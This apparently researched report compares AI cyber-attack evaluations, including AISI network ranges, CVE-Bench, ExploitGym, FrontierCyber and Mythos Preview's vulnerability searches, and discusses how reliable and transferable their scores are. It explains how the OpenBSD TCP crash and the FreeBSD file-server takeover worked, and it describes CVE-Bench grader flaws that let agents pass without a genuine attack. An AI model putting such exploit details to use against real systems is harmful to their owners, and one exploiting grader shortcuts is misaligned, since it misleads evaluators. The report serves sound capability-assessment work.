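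A second test, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The attack has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The table takes GPT-5.5's average from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and the other results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during its development.

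| Model | The Last Ones, complete runs | Average steps, out of 32 | Cooling Tower, complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | About 22 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 | None |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%, so the newer checkpoint's lead on The Last Ones could be luck. GPT-5.5's result has also varied, from two of ten in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) to the three of ten AISI reported a few weeks later.

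The first checkpoint's failure on Cooling Tower revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the simulation's office network. The newer checkpoint's three complete runs are better evidence, but they come from one small simulated system, and control systems in real plants may differ a lot from it.

These tests come from outside the companies that built the models, and they include work that a harness would make unnecessary, such as finding a route from one computer to the next. But they are easier than many real attacks because the agent starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has gained access, but AISI can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

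In 2026, AI agents also breached real organisations' systems during tests. These breaches show that such attacks can succeed outside a simulation, but calculating a success rate would also require a count of the failed attempts. David Slater, co-founder of the AI security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that researchers are still "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment.

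### Web applications and bug bounties

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications, all published between May 1 and June 14, 2024. Each task runs the application in containers, often with a separate database. The agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight goals, such as reading a secret table, logging in as the administrator or making the site unresponsive. In the "zero-day" setting, the agent gets no information about the flaw, while in the "one-day" setting it gets the public description.

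One task uses Tutor LMS, a WordPress plugin for online courses. Several of its functions didn't check whether a user had permission to call them, so someone without an account could add, change or delete data. OSS-Fuzz wouldn't have supplied this case, because the plugin is written in PHP.

CVE-Bench includes only free, open-source applications. Zhu and colleagues left out flaws that they couldn't reproduce or that depended on a particular platform, such as Windows. Setting up and exploiting each vulnerability took them 5 to 24 hours. They also told agents not to guess passwords by brute force and used random strings as administrator passwords, so CVE-Bench doesn't measure success with weak passwords either.

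Reported scores have risen steeply, as a compilation in *CyberEvolver* (2026) shows. The figures are for a single attempt at each task.

| Date | System | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best original agent, zero-day | 8.0% |
| January 2026 | PenForge | 20.5% |
| February 2026 | AXE | 25.0% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, zero-day, 34 of the 40 tasks | 90.0% |

The 90% comes from OpenAI's own test, and nobody has independently checked it. GPT-5.3-Codex received neither a description of the flaw nor the source code, so it had less help than a CyberGym agent. But the applications are open source, so the model may have seen their code during training.

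OpenAI also used version 1.0 of CVE-Bench, which had flaws in its automatic grading. For one type of database attack, the grader looked for a `SLEEP` command in the log without checking that the database had executed it. An audit estimated that this could overstate performance by 32.5%. In another task, the web application was supposed to contact a certain server, but an agent could pass by contacting that server directly. Blocking this shortcut lowered success rates by 10%.

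*CyberEvolver* describes a third fault, in the WordPress tasks. The grader counted a change from the application's initial state as a successful attack, but it could record that state before WordPress had finished setting up its database. The rest of the setup could then count as a successful attack even if the agent did nothing. Version 2.0 of CVE-Bench included corrections based on the audit, and the *CyberEvolver* team fixed the WordPress fault. Faulty grading may have made the 90% too high, but it is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 8%. AXE's 25% in the same month is a poor check on the 90%, because AXE used a different agent and different test conditions.

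A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a flaw. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measured the value of AI attacks and defences in dollars. According to Shi and colleagues, it covers finding, triggering and fixing 40 vulnerabilities from 25 projects, with every task prepared by hand. Epoch AI's 2026 collection of about 15 cyber tests doesn't include BountyBench, so the collection doesn't help to compare recent models' results on bounties with their results on CyberGym. A payment may reflect a flaw's importance better than a crash does, but it also depends on the company's budget and programme rules.

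### Operating systems, phones and compiled programs

When Anthropic searched operating systems for vulnerabilities, it gave Mythos Preview the source code but no fuzzing harness. Carlini and colleagues first had the model rank the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. They then started a container with the software, asked the model to find a vulnerability and assigned each run a different file.

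One search found a 27-year-old flaw in the TCP code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. TCP is the protocol most internet connections use. When some data goes missing, the receiver can tell the sender which later parts have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of holes, the parts the receiver hasn't yet acknowledged. The code checked that the end of an acknowledged range was valid, but not the start.

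To cause a crash, a single acknowledgement must remove the only hole in the list and also make OpenBSD add a new one. This requires the start of the range to be both below the hole and above the last acknowledged byte, which should be impossible. But TCP numbers bytes with 32-bit integers that wrap around to zero. If the attacker chooses a start about 2³¹ away from the real data, OpenBSD's comparison overflows and both conditions appear true. OpenBSD then writes through a null pointer and crashes.

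The search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the TCP flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have picked it out in advance. A success rate per run would mean little, since most runs were on other files.

Mythos Preview also wrote a working attack on FreeBSD's file-sharing server. The server copied up to 400 bytes into a 96-byte space, which let an attacker without an account take full control of the computer. The attack first had to send a valid 16-byte identifier, which depended on the computer's identity and start time. Mythos Preview found another request that revealed the identity and roughly when the file server had started. It then split the attack across six messages because one was too small. With a harness that called the faulty function directly, it would not have needed to find the identifier.

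The Linux kernel was harder. Several thousand scans found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but Mythos Preview couldn't turn any of them into a working attack. It did better when it started with access to the computer. Carlini and colleagues gave it 100 known kernel flaws, from which it picked 40 that seemed exploitable. It wrote working attacks for more than half of those, or at least 21% of the original 100. In ExploitGym, it solved only 12 of 193 kernel tasks (6%). Carlini and colleagues let it combine the given flaw with others, while ExploitGym limited it to two hours. The results for one model on one kernel range from 6% to over 50%, depending on the choice of flaws and the rules.

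For closed-source software, Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from the compiled program, then search both versions for flaws. They say this produced attacks that crash servers, take full control of smartphones through their firmware, and give an ordinary user more rights on desktop operating systems. They don't give a success rate or the number of products searched. As evidence, they published cryptographic hashes, short codes that will later let outsiders verify that Anthropic had the reports in April 2026, though the hashes can't show that the attacks work.

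The table compares the outside evidence for this claim and others about current software. The V8 claim comes from Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026).

| Claim | Tester | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD crash | Anthropic | Flaw fixed in OpenBSD |
| FreeBSD attack | Anthropic | Public CVE entry, and another company exploited the flaw with Opus 4.6 and human guidance |
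| Closed-source programs and phone firmware | Anthropic | None |
| Two flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | OpenAI | Fix and CVE number from Google |
| Phone and database flaws in FrontierCyber | Irregular, with OpenAI | None published |

Companies that searched their own products provide indirect evidence about proprietary software. Epoch AI counted published vulnerabilities at 21 organisations and found 262% more high- and critical-severity ones in May 2026 than in the 2025 baseline. The increase began with the release of Mythos Preview, but spending on such searches also rose sharply, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. These companies could also read their own source code.

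Irregular's FrontierCyber tests models on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. The agent gets a goal, such as reading another app's files on a phone, but no suggested route. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on 226 challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%).

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
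| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular's difficulty predictions don't fit the results well except at the Elite level. Sol did about equally well at the first three levels, and Astra solved more of the Hard challenges than the Medium ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives an earlier Sol score of 19 out of 197 (10%) on a different set of challenges. A FrontierCyber percentage therefore doesn't give a success rate for products in general.

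Some of the flaws involve permissions. On one phone, Astra found that an app allowed only to read text messages could also change or delete them. Sol found that a malicious app could read, modify or delete other apps' files on several phone models. A CyberGym task can't represent either flaw. Both models also found serious flaws in a widely used database system. Astra successfully attacked a browser's JavaScript engine too, but with the browser's isolation switched off, so the attack wouldn't have been enough to take over an ordinary browser.

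### The same models on different tests

If CyberGym measures general hacking ability, models should rank in a similar order on other targets. The table includes CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete multi-stage attacks. The CyberGym scores for GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, are OpenAI's figures, taken from Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. The CyScenarioBench scores come from Epoch AI.

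| Model | CyberGym | The Last Ones, complete runs | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 83.8% | Not given | 36.7% |
| Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 6 of 10 (newer checkpoint) | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.6% | None of 10 | Not given |

Wherever two tests cover the same models, the models rank in the same order on both. This is weak evidence that scores carry over to other kinds of target, because two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six, and two rankings of two models would match half the time. Newer models also tend to do better on almost every test, so the rankings could match even if the tests required different skills.

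Gaps between models on CyberGym don't carry over to other kinds of target. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are only 1.3 points apart on CyberGym, but the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed The Last Ones twice as often as GPT-5.5. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated. It found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague, and it cites Anthropic's report that leading models crash the program in at least 95% of tasks when a crash from any flaw counts. Test conditions also affect scores. Epoch AI uses a later score of 74% for Opus 4.6, over seven points above Anthropic's earlier figure.

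ExploitGym allows a cleaner comparison, because Wang and colleagues ran every model under the same rules. The table turns their counts into success rates.

| Model | OSS-Fuzz projects (520 tasks) | V8 and Linux kernel (378 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 20.6% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.7% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.3% | 4.2% |

Mythos Preview's clear lead on OSS-Fuzz projects almost disappeared on the other targets, and GPT-5.5 led 22 to 12 on the kernel tasks. Someone who had seen only the OSS-Fuzz results would have wrongly expected Mythos Preview to be better at attacking Linux under these conditions. V8 and the kernel, like the OSS-Fuzz projects, are written largely in C and C++, so scores could carry over even less well to web applications or company networks.

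Another comparison uses Sol's and Astra's scores on ExploitGym and on SRE-Bench, which tests how well a model understands compiled programs without their source code. Both sets of scores are OpenAI's figures, as reproduced in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and have not been independently checked.

| Test | Main targets | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's score divided by Sol's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | OSS-Fuzz projects, V8 and Linux | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.4 |
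| SRE-Bench | Compiled programs | 55.9% | 88.0% | 1.6 |
| CyScenarioBench | Multi-stage attacks | 27% | 59% | 2.2 |
| FrontierCyber | Current software and devices | 15% | 38% | 2.5 |

Astra's improvement over Sol was smallest on ExploitGym, the only one of the four tests known to draw mainly on OSS-Fuzz projects. Anyone who used that score to estimate how much more dangerous Astra was would have expected a 40% increase, but its success rate on current products was about 150% higher than Sol's. These results come from one pair of models from one company, and another pair could show the opposite pattern.
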